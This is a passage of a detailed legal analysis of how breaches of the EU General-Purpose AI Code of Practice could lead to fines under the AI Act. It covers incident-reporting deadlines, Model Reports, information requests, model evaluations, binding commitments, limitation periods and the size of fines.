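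The company could reply that the legislators chose not to set a deadline in days, since they did set limits of 2, 10 and 15 days in Article 73 of the Act for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Commission might also cite Article 73, because three of the Code's deadlines use the same figures for broadly similar harms. But the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there. Whether a delay is undue also depends on the reasons for it. If the company spent the week helping the retailer shut the attackers out, and had told the AI Office informally on the second day, a court might well excuse the late report.

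The Code's deadline is best seen as a benchmark. Missing it by a day proves very little, but a report six weeks late would be unduly delayed even if the Code did not exist. A week's delay is enough for the Commission to demand an explanation, and the case would probably depend on how good that explanation was.

Meeting the benchmark does not fully protect a company either. Suppose a signatory knew on the first day that its model had contributed to a death and had all the information it needed to report, but waited until the tenth day. It would have kept its commitment, but the Commission could still argue that it had delayed unduly.

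The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), was written for AI systems. It covers the other harms in the table but does not list cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission states in its guidelines that the AI Office considers the reporting duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, because they may have implications for the duties to mitigate systemic risk and protect the model.

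That reading makes sense, but it comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, as the Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers on them. The signatory in the example could therefore argue that the Act did not require it to report the theft. It could add that the attackers broke into the retailer's network and left the model and its infrastructure untouched. A signatory that reported a death late would have no such argument. The point could soon matter, since the summer 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also intrusions into other organisations' systems.

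#### Describing one method: nobody responsible for systemic risk

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. In Measure 8.1, signatories promise to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how systemic risk is managed, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

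Article 55 has no equivalent to this. The closest text is recital 114 of the Act, which is not binding and mentions accountability and governance processes only as an example of what providers might put in place.

A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it adopts a specific arrangement described in the Code. Among other things, a board committee or independent body must oversee systemic risk, and the executive who monitors that risk must not also run the research or product work that creates it. The presumption does not extend to compliance with the Act. A company can choose a different arrangement without breaking Measure 8.1, provided that it allocates the responsibilities in a way that suits its structure.

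Suppose a signatory releases a model without allocating any of the four responsibilities, which breaches Measure 8.1. Before release, however, its safety team tested the model thoroughly, found that it could help attackers write malicious software, added safeguards and tested it again. Article 55(1)(b) requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the company can show that it did. If the work was good enough, the company has shown alternative adequate means of compliance, and the missing allocation proves only that it breached the Code.

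The outcome changes if the test results lay unread for two months because it was nobody's job to act on them, and the company released the model in the meantime. The Commission could then argue that the company had failed to mitigate a risk its own tests had revealed. The unread results would be the main evidence of the infringement. The broken commitment would help explain how the infringement happened and make negligence easier to show, since the company had promised to put somebody in charge.

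#### How much weight does the Commission's report on Commitment 8 have?

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It comes from DG CNECT, the department that includes the AI Office. The report analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment's three measures, takes account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest", and provides a detailed checklist for it.

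The report would have only modest weight in a dispute over a fine, because it creates no duties and interprets the Code rather than the Act. Even a persuasive reading of Commitment 8 can only clarify what signatories have promised. The report's abstract describes what providers are "required" to do, but these are requirements only in the sense that signatories must meet them to keep their commitment.

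The report also ranks below the Commission's guidelines. The Commission formally approved the content of those guidelines and has stated that it will base its enforcement on them, but even these guidelines are not binding. In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise that they should read the chapter together with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", but it is doubtful whether a report about the Code counts as such guidance.

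The report will probably matter more in supervision. Officials may use the checklist to decide what to ask. A signatory that has followed it will have a strong argument that it kept Commitment 8, but one that departs from it has not necessarily broken the commitment. Since the Commission's own department thought Measure 8.1 needed clarifying, the Commission would struggle to show that a company was negligent for adopting a different but reasonable reading before the report came out.

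### Can a signatory use other measures that work as well?

The Code has no general rule that lets a signatory replace any measure with something equally effective. The closest text is recital (f) of the Safety and Security chapter, where signatories recognise that more efficient ways of achieving equal or better safety should count as advancing the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". This encourages companies to find better methods but does not release them from the measures they committed to.

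Measure 6.2, on cybersecurity, allows signatories to depart from certain listed security mitigations, for example because of how their organisation or infrastructure works, if they use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They promise to justify the alternatives in the model report they send to the AI Office. A company that does both has kept its commitment.

Other measures are flexible because they use the word "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, as long as they are suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company that had developed a better way of testing for dangerous capabilities could therefore use it and still adhere to the Code. Under Measure 10.1, signatories promise to record why they chose the practices or methods they rely on.

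Signatories have much less flexibility when a measure requires a specific act or sets a deadline. A signatory cannot make up for a late incident report by making it unusually thorough, and it cannot publish a summary of its safety framework instead of giving the AI Office the full text.

A provider can comply with the Act by any adequate means, so the Act may allow a substitute that the Code does not. But a signatory that uses such a substitute is in a weaker position, because it has to persuade the Commission that its method satisfies the Act. A signatory that uses an alternative under Measure 6.2 is still following the Code and can rely on it.

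### The signatory's own documents as evidence

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter promise to keep extensive records of how they manage risk, and some of these records could be used against them. The most important are the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Reports, which cover individual models. Signatories promise to give the AI Office access to both. They may redact only the Model Reports, and only where national security laws require it.

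In its Model Report, a company has to justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The Commission could use these conditions to test whether the justification still holds. Suppose a company writes in its report that the risks are acceptable as long as the model cannot run code without supervision. Three months later, it adds a tool that lets the model do this, without updating the report or reassessing the risks. The company has broken Measure 7.6, under which it should have finished the update before making the change available. The Commission could also quote the report to argue that the company's risk assessment was out of date, which would be a failure under Article 55(1)(b).

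The evidence would be stronger still if the company had concluded that the risks were not acceptable and released the model anyway. That would break Measure 4.2 and would be hard to describe as adequate mitigation under the Act.

Signatories also promise to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months once they have placed a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Under Measure 1.3, the assessment must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last one. If there is a risk of further lapses, the signatory must make a plan to prevent them. The Commission could ask for these assessments, but Measure 1.4 does not require signatories to send them to the AI Office automatically.

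An admission in such an assessment would be strong evidence of what happened, because companies rarely report failings that did not occur. In cartel cases, EU courts treat statements against a company's own interests as particularly reliable. But the company would be admitting only that it had departed from its framework, and a company may fall short of an ambitious framework and still comply with the Act. If the framework called for three rounds of testing and the company carried out two, the Commission would still have to show that two were not enough under Article 55.

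This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks and record few lapses, because a specific and honest company gives the Commission more to use against it. The Code reduces the problem to some extent, because leaving known lapses out of an assessment would break Measure 1.3. A court would also be unlikely to believe a company that had concealed them. Good records can also help a signatory, as in the example under Commitment 8, where the company's best defence was its record of the tests it had carried out.

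Recital (j) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter records the signatories' understanding that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". So the Commission should not treat a company's filing of a report, by itself, as proof of an infringement, but the recital does not prevent it from using the facts in the report. Those facts may be damaging, since a full report includes an analysis of root causes and of any safeguards that failed. The recital does not mention lapses recorded in a framework assessment.

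Competition law also gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not force a company to give answers that would amount to admitting one. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, it will do little to protect frameworks, Model Reports and self-assessments, because these documents exist before the Commission asks for them.

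A company's own documents may also fail to satisfy the AI Office. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). As of 6 December, the EU was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

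## How does a suspected breach lead to a fine?

A broken commitment can lead to a fine only through the AI Act's enforcement procedure. The AI Office can ask about the breach informally, demand information, test the model and request changes. If the Commission then wants to fine the provider, it opens proceedings, sends preliminary findings, considers the reply and adopts a decision, which the provider can challenge in court.

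The main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains many of the procedural details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The public record so far contains no step beyond requests for information, so the later steps are untested.

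The earlier example of an outdated Model Report illustrates the procedure. The report had called the risks acceptable only while the model could not run code without supervision, but the company then added a tool that lets it do so. Suppose the company released the tool on 1 September 2026, completed the missing risk assessment on 15 October, and has an annual turnover of €10 billion.

### Monitoring and informal talks

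The Code matters most at the start of this process. If an official reads about the new tool and finds that the company did not update its Model Report first, as it promised in Measure 7.6, the official has an obvious reason to contact the company. Information may also come from outside the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on those providers' models.

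The AI Office would probably begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal discussion of how the company meets its duties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach".

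The company might be able to settle the matter at this stage by showing the AI Office its October assessment and correcting its procedures. It may still have infringed Article 55(1)(b) in the six weeks before the assessment, but under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose fines, so it does not have to pursue every infringement.

However, the company has no right to an informal warning. Articles 91 to 93 allow the AI Office to hold a more formal "structured dialogue" before using each power, but they do not require one.

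### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Act sets no minimum time for replying. Under the Implementing Regulation, the provider can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons.

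The Commission can therefore ask about a Code commitment only if the answer helps it assess compliance with the Act. This condition rarely limits the Commission much. In the example, when the company updated its Model Report is relevant to whether it assessed its risks properly under Article 55.

The Commission could even send routine requests to every signatory. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) suggested that the AI Office ask all signatories to show how they are meeting their commitments, to expose gaps before they become accepted practice. Such requests would be lawful if their stated purpose was to check compliance with the Act.

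#### A misleading answer about the Code

A company can be fined for giving the AI Office an incorrect answer, even when it can't be fined for the broken commitment itself. Suppose the AI Office asks a signatory when it assessed the risks of its new tool. The company says August, before the release, but it actually did the assessment in October, after the release. The assessment found that the risks had been low all along, and the Commission concludes that the company did not infringe Article 55. The Commission can still fine the company for giving the wrong date.

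The Commission could still fine the company for its answer. Article 101(1)(b) covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the information does not conceal an infringement and the question was about a Code commitment. The Commission would have to show that the company gave the wrong date intentionally or negligently, and might well be able to do so with internal emails. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving misleading answers or refusing an information request is "finable on its own".

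A company can also mislead by leaving something out. If it were asked what it had done before release and sent the October assessment without a date, the answer would be misleading even though the document was genuine. Under Article 91(5), the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyer supplies.

An opinion that the Commission disagrees with is not necessarily incorrect information. For example, a company might tell the AI Office that it has allocated responsibility for systemic risk "appropriately" under Commitment 8. To show that this information was incorrect, the Commission would need to find a false or missing fact, such as an oversight committee that never met. A careful signatory will therefore describe what it did separately from its view that this satisfied the Code.

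The maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for violating Article 55. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for this. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

### Evaluating the model

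Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, for two purposes. The first is to assess compliance when the information gathered from the company under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. A signatory with thorough records may therefore avoid a compliance evaluation, but the AI Office can still test its model for systemic risks.

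Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission issues a decision specifying what access it needs for the evaluation and by when. This can include the source code, the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

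The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, it must consider factors such as shared ownership and any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The Code has little effect at this step. A signatory that has already let external evaluators test its model under the Code may have useful results to offer, but it cannot use that testing as a reason to refuse the Commission access. Under Article 101(1)(d), the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

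### Requested measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a systemic risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first power does not mention Article 55, the relevant article in the example, so the Commission could not use it to request that the company comply with its duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission would have to evaluate the model before requesting mitigation measures but, oddly, not before requesting withdrawal. Still, the principle of proportionality would prevent it from withdrawing a model merely because a report was six weeks out of date.

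This gap does not prevent a fine. Under Article 101(1)(a), the Commission does not need to request any measure before it fines a provider for violating Article 55. The gap matters more when the Commission wants a company to change its behaviour quickly, without a long case.

The Commission can base a request on the Code. For example, it might request a safeguard that the company has already promised in its Safety and Security Framework.

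#### How a binding commitment differs from a Code commitment

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid a requested measure by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. In the example, the company might offer to let the model run code only in an isolated environment until an outside laboratory has tested it. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

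| | Code commitment | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How the company makes it | By signing the Code | By offering it during a structured dialogue |
| Who can make it | Any current or future provider of a general-purpose model | A provider of a model with systemic risk |
| What it covers | Documentation, copyright and systemic risk, in wording common to all signatories | Measures against a particular systemic risk |
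| What makes it compulsory | Nothing; it stays voluntary | A Commission decision |
| What the company gains | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | An end to the Commission's action on that risk |

Christoph compares binding commitments to those in EU competition law, which let a company resolve an investigation without a formal finding against it. Regulation 1/2003 explicitly lists breaking such a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million because the company had failed to show millions of Windows users the browser choice screen it promised in 2009.

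#### Which ground covers a broken binding commitment?

Article 101(1) of the AI Act does not list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine. Two of the listed grounds might cover such a breach, but neither fits well.

Ground (c) covers failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". It is unclear whether this includes binding commitments. They arise under the same article and serve the same purpose as requested measures, and a company that offers a commitment to avoid a request should not escape a fine by breaking it. However, the company offers the commitment and the Commission does not request it. The Implementing Regulation also mentions requested measures and binding commitments separately, which suggests that the Commission sees them as different.

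Ground (a) covers infringement of the Act's "relevant provisions". The Commission could argue that a provider which disobeys a decision under Article 93(3) infringes that provision, but Article 93(3) only sets out what the Commission may do and does not expressly require anything of the provider. The EU's legislators also listed breaches of binding commitments separately from infringements in Article 75c of the AI Act and in the Digital Services Act, as discussed earlier.

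Ground (c) fits a broken binding commitment better, because it at least refers to Article 93 and to steps that a particular provider must take. A provider could still challenge a fine based only on such a breach, because EU penalties need a clear legal basis.

The Commission would have safer options. It could fine the company for the violation of Article 55 it originally suspected, if it could prove it. Or, if an evaluation had raised serious concern, it could formally request the measures the company had promised, and then fine the company under ground (c) if it refused. Either would take longer than the equivalent procedure in competition law, which somewhat weakens the incentive to keep a binding commitment.

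### Opening proceedings and interim measures

Under Article 5 of its Implementing Regulation, the European Commission can open proceedings that could lead to a fine for conduct listed in Article 101. A broken Code commitment is not on that list, so the Commission must also suspect conduct that is. In the example, it would open proceedings over a suspected violation of Article 55(1)(b) and use the outdated Model Report as evidence.

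The Commission may start investigating and use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings. It may never open proceedings if the company resolves the problem.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. It also needs a *prima facie* finding that the Act has been infringed, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. Breaking a Code commitment would not be enough on its own.

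A provider might challenge the Commission's authority to create the power to take interim measures. The Implementing Regulation rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings, along with procedural safeguards. Neither article mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a model's withdrawal, and that the Implementing Regulation only sets out how to act quickly. This argument is good for a withdrawal but less convincing for measures that Article 93 does not mention.

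The Commission may also be unable to fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure, because Article 101(1) does not list this as a ground for a fine either. The Commission would have a clearer legal basis for a fine if it made the same demand under Article 93.

### Preliminary findings and the provider's reply

Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft Implementing Regulation allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence in annexes, with at most 4,700 characters per page. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

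Both sides can use the Code at this stage. The Commission may cite the company's failure to update its Model Report. The company may reply that it managed the risk in another way, for example by automatically stopping any program that tried to reach the internet, and attach records to prove it. The company can also challenge any passage in the findings that shows only a breach of the Code, because the Commission must explain how the missing update led to inadequate risk assessment under Article 55.

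The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. But the Commission might not be able to fine a company for a false statement in the reply, because ground (b) may apply only to answers to formal requests.

#### Access to the file

Once the provider receives the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission must give it the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider can see the unredacted documents in the rest of the file. They may not share the contents with the provider. Neither the provider nor these experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

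A file could contain material from other signatories, such as a competitor's Model Report that the Commission compared with the company's risk assessment. Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document agrees that the Commission may grant access to it under these rules. However, the article concerns documents that the Commission obtained for the purposes of proceedings, so it is doubtful whether it covers a report that the competitor sent earlier to meet its commitment under the Code. A signatory concerned about disclosure should clearly mark its business secrets when it submits a report.

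### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company building on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the proceedings.

Under Article 6(2) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can later reopen the case by another decision if requested measures prove ineffective, the provider breaks a binding commitment, the closing decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

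The article does not mention Code commitments. Suppose the Commission closed the case because the company promised to follow Measure 7.6, and the company then released another tool without updating its report. The Commission would have an express reason to reopen the case if it had made that promise binding under Article 93(3), but otherwise it would have only another breach of the Code to rely on.

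The omission has a limited effect. The list of reasons is not exhaustive, because it follows the word "including". If the company had never intended to keep its promise, the closing decision might have relied on misleading information. The Commission could also open new proceedings over the second tool if it suspected that its release violated the Act.

### Limitation periods

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues over time, the five years start when it ends. In the example, the company arguably violated Article 55 from 1 September until it completed the assessment on 15 October 2026, so the Commission would have until mid-October 2031.

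Any step the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the five-year period. These steps include requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. If the Commission sent a request on 1 February 2027, the new period would run until early February 2032. Further requests could extend it again, up to a total of ten years, which would end in mid-October 2036. Time during which a Commission decision is before the EU courts does not count towards that limit.

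The listed steps do not include informal technical compliance dialogues. The list is not exhaustive, but a provider could argue that a routine meeting was part of ordinary supervision and did not restart the limitation period. The Commission can avoid this dispute by sending a formal request.

Once a fining decision becomes final, the Commission has a further five years to collect the fine. Steps to enforce payment also restart this period.

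### How large can the fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher when that turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
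| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The €15 million limit is therefore proportionally harsher for small companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of that amount. Article 99, which covers other companies under the Act, gives small and medium-sized businesses the lower of the two limits. Article 101 contains no such rule, so a small provider has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

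If a provider belongs to a larger group, the maximum fine depends on whether the Commission can count the whole group's turnover. Assuming that it can, Christoph calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice allowed group turnover to be counted for fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the GDPR refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in competition law can mean a whole corporate group, while Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "providers". The Commission will probably argue for group turnover, since a company could otherwise lower its maximum fine by placing its models with a small subsidiary.

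The Commission would set most fines well below the maximum. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. In the example, the company went six weeks without an adequate assessment and nobody was harmed, so a fine close to €300 million would be very hard to defend. If attackers had used the tool to shut down a hospital network, or if the company had ignored warnings from its own staff, the Commission could justify a much larger fine.

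### Intent and negligence

Article 101 does not define intent or negligence, but the Court of Justice has interpreted the same words in other fields.

In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if its lawyers had advised that the conduct was legal. The Court took a similar approach to GDPR fines in two judgments of 5 December 2023 (Rost 2025, *Die Geldbuße im Datenschutz*, a lecture by the data protection commissioner of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt). The authority must prove intent or negligence, but it does not have to show that the company's management knew of the infringement.

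If the Court applied this test to the AI Act, a provider could not escape a fine merely by saying it had misunderstood Article 55. The Commission would look at what the company knew, or should have known, about its own conduct. In the example, the company looks at least negligent, because it knew it had added the tool and its Model Report listed unsupervised code as the condition under which its safety case would fail.

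Signing the Code makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance of the AI Act. This gives the Commission only a small advantage, because most large AI developers know about the Act whether or not they sign. Meta, for example, publicly refused to sign and could not plausibly claim ignorance of the Act.

A signatory's records will usually be better evidence than its signature of whether a breach was intentional or negligent. If an employee asked for a new risk assessment and a manager decided to release the tool without one, the Commission would have evidence of intent. Negligence would be more likely if the company had a procedure for updating the report but the reminder went to someone who had left.

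The Code can also protect a company. Suppose a signatory carefully follows a measure that the Commission later considers insufficient under the Act. The Commission would have difficulty arguing that the company was negligent to rely on the Code, because the Commission itself found the Code adequate, unless the company had information showing that the measure wasn't working.

### Do Code commitments lower or raise the fine?

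When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the provider's commitments under the Code. Under the last sentence of Article 101(1), the Commission "shall also into account commitments" made under Article 93(3) or in codes of practice. The word "take" is missing, but the meaning is clear. The sentence does not specify whether the commitments should make the fine smaller or larger.

The Commission's guidelines are more specific than the Act. Under them, the Commission "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, also describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. The word "implemented" matters because the Act refers to commitments "made", and a company that signs the Code and ignores it has made commitments without implementing them. PYMNTS, a business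 news site, quotes the Commission as promising to consider commitments "made" in the Code "favourably", but a court would be unlikely to reward a signature alone.

Mitigation will probably be most useful to companies that keep most but not all of their commitments, because a signatory that kept every relevant commitment would rarely be fined. The company in the example might show that it had tested its model thoroughly, reported incidents on time and updated all its previous reports. The Commission could then reasonably treat the missing update as a lapse in an otherwise serious programme. Keeping the Copyright commitment would help the company much less, because that commitment is unrelated to systemic risk.

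#### Could a broken commitment make the fine larger?

Some arguments support treating a broken commitment as an aggravating factor. The phrase "take into account" is neutral, and legislators who wanted to allow only reductions could have said so. Signatories also benefit from the Commission's trust, so a company that signed the Code and secretly disregarded it has arguably behaved worse than one that openly refused to sign. Similarly, the GDPR fining guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, allow an authority to treat the breach of a code of conduct as aggravating if the breach is directly relevant to the infringement.

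On the other hand, the AI Act guidelines mention only mitigation. Raising a fine because a company broke a voluntary commitment would also come close to fining it for the breach itself, which Article 101 does not allow. And it could leave a signatory worse off than a non-signatory. Suppose the Commission would fine a non-signatory €40 million for an infringement, but reduce this to €30 million for a signatory that had largely kept its commitments. A signatory that broke them and simply lost the reduction would pay €40 million, the same as the non-signatory. If the Commission instead raised the fine to €50 million, the signatory would pay €10 million more than if it had never signed.

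A signatory would most likely lose the reduction. The Commission can still impose a larger fine if the facts behind the breach make the infringement itself more serious. If the company deliberately skipped the risk assessment to release its tool before a competitor's, the Commission could treat the infringement as intentional and therefore more serious. It would then be punishing how the company violated Article 55, and it could do the same to a non-signatory. Deceiving the AI Office about adherence would also be a reason for a higher fine, but the Commission should not count that deception here if it also fines the company for it under ground (b).

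### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider normally has two months to challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the higher court, the Court of Justice. A challenge does not automatically suspend the duty to pay, though in competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee until the courts have ruled.

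The courts can examine whether the Commission proved the infringement and interpreted the Act correctly. If the Commission relies on a missed Code deadline without showing a violation of Article 55, the company can ask the General Court to annul the decision.

Under Article 101(5), the courts also have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They rarely increase fines in competition cases, but a company that challenges the amount takes that risk. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the judges, who could give a company more credit for following the Code than the Commission did, or decide that a broken commitment warranted a higher fine.

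## What did the lenient first year cover?

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act, but the Commission could not fine them if they didn't. The Act itself created this gap for every provider. The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that needed time to carry out their commitments. It is less clear whether the Commission has to keep that promise, and whether it can now fine companies for what they did during that year.

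### What the Act postponed

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* starts the Act's chapter on penalties on the same day as the duties for general-purpose models, "with the exception of Article 101". The legislators therefore delayed only the fines for providers of general-purpose models, not the Act's other penalties.

The powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures are in Chapter IX, which began to apply a year after the duties did, along with most of the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepted that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" during the first year, but added that this did not call the duties into question.

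The Commission's one formal power from the start was to designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52. It also expected providers training or planning to train such a model to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025.

Providers' duties already applied during the lenient first year, but nobody could yet fine them for a violation. A provider that released a new model in October 2025 without any technical documentation violated Article 53 on the day of the release. When the year ended, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that "the grace period is over", which is a fair description of the fines but a misleading one of the duties.

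### Two versions of the promise

The Commission made its promise to signatories twice in the summer of 2025, in different words. In its questions and answers on the final Code, it says that if signatories do not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and will not reproach them for violating the Act. In its guidance on signing, it says only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments.

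| | Questions and answers on the Code | Guidance on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Providers that adhere to the Code | Signatories |
| Commitments not yet carried out | Not a broken commitment | Not necessarily a broken commitment |
| Violations of the AI Act | No reproach from the AI Office | Not mentioned |
| Period | The first year from 2 August 2025 | No end date |
| Reason given | To let companies keep releasing models in the EU without delay | The Code was new, and some measures take time |
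| What the AI Office will help with | Full compliance | Adherence to the Code |

The word "necessarily" lets the AI Office judge each case. Suppose two signatories had not finished the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 by November 2025, but one had hired a team and was halfway through, while the other had not started. The guidance on signing would allow the AI Office to conclude that only the second had broken its commitment, whereas the questions and answers, read literally, would have required it to treat both as acting in good faith.

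Both versions protect companies that are slow to start, but not obviously a signatory that carried out a measure and later abandoned it, or one that never intended to carry it out.

It is also unclear how long a company could take to implement the Code. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm summary, interprets the promise in the questions and answers as lasting until 2 August 2026. This is the natural reading, because the passage begins with "the first year" and ends with a warning about fines from that date. Still, a signatory that had done nothing by June 2026 would have had trouble arguing that it had only failed to implement the Code "immediately".

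The leniency described in the questions and answers does not cover a company that signed in September 2026, because the first year had ended. The company could try to rely on the guidance on signing, which has no end date. However, the Commission justified its leniency there by saying that the Code had been published "only recently", and by September 2026 the Code was more than a year old.

The promise not to reproach signatories for violating the Act covers those that have not fully implemented their commitments, so it should also be limited to the duties that those commitments serve. A signatory that failed to publish a training-data summary could not rely on it, because the Code has no commitment to publish one. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it could rely on the promise for that chapter's duties but not for transparency or copyright.

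### Does the promise bind the Commission?

Under the EU principle of legitimate expectations, a company can ask a court to annul a decision that goes back on a clear assurance from an EU institution. The Court of Justice requires the assurance to be "precise, unconditional and consistent", as quoted in Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid*. The assurance can take any form, so a web page could qualify.

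The information must also come from "authorised and reliable sources", according to settled case law in a judgment reproduced by Nordic Procurement Enforcement. A promise that conflicts with the legislation, however clear, does not create a legitimate expectation.

Companies often lose these cases because they never received a precise assurance. A leading example is the European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment in *Masdar* (Case C‑47/07 P). Masdar was a subcontractor on EU assistance programmes. The Commission discovered irregularities by the main contractor and stopped paying it, which left Masdar unpaid too. Masdar argued that the Commission had led it to expect payment if it finished the work. The Court rejected the claim because the Commission's encouragement to continue was not a precise assurance that it would pay. The EU courts apply the same test to the institutions' own staff, as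 in *Holtbecker v Commission* (1992), which concerned an official's sickness insurance.

A signatory has a better case than Masdar did, at least if it relies on the questions and answers. The wording "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" is fairly precise, and the text specifies who benefits and for what period. The Commission, which decides on fines, published it on its official website.

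The promise is also compatible with the Act, as long as it is read as a promise about enforcement. The Commission does not have to pursue every infringement, so it can say in advance that it will not pursue some. It could not promise that conduct violating Article 53 was lawful. The Commission seems to have respected this distinction in its guidelines, where it insisted that the duties applied throughout the year.

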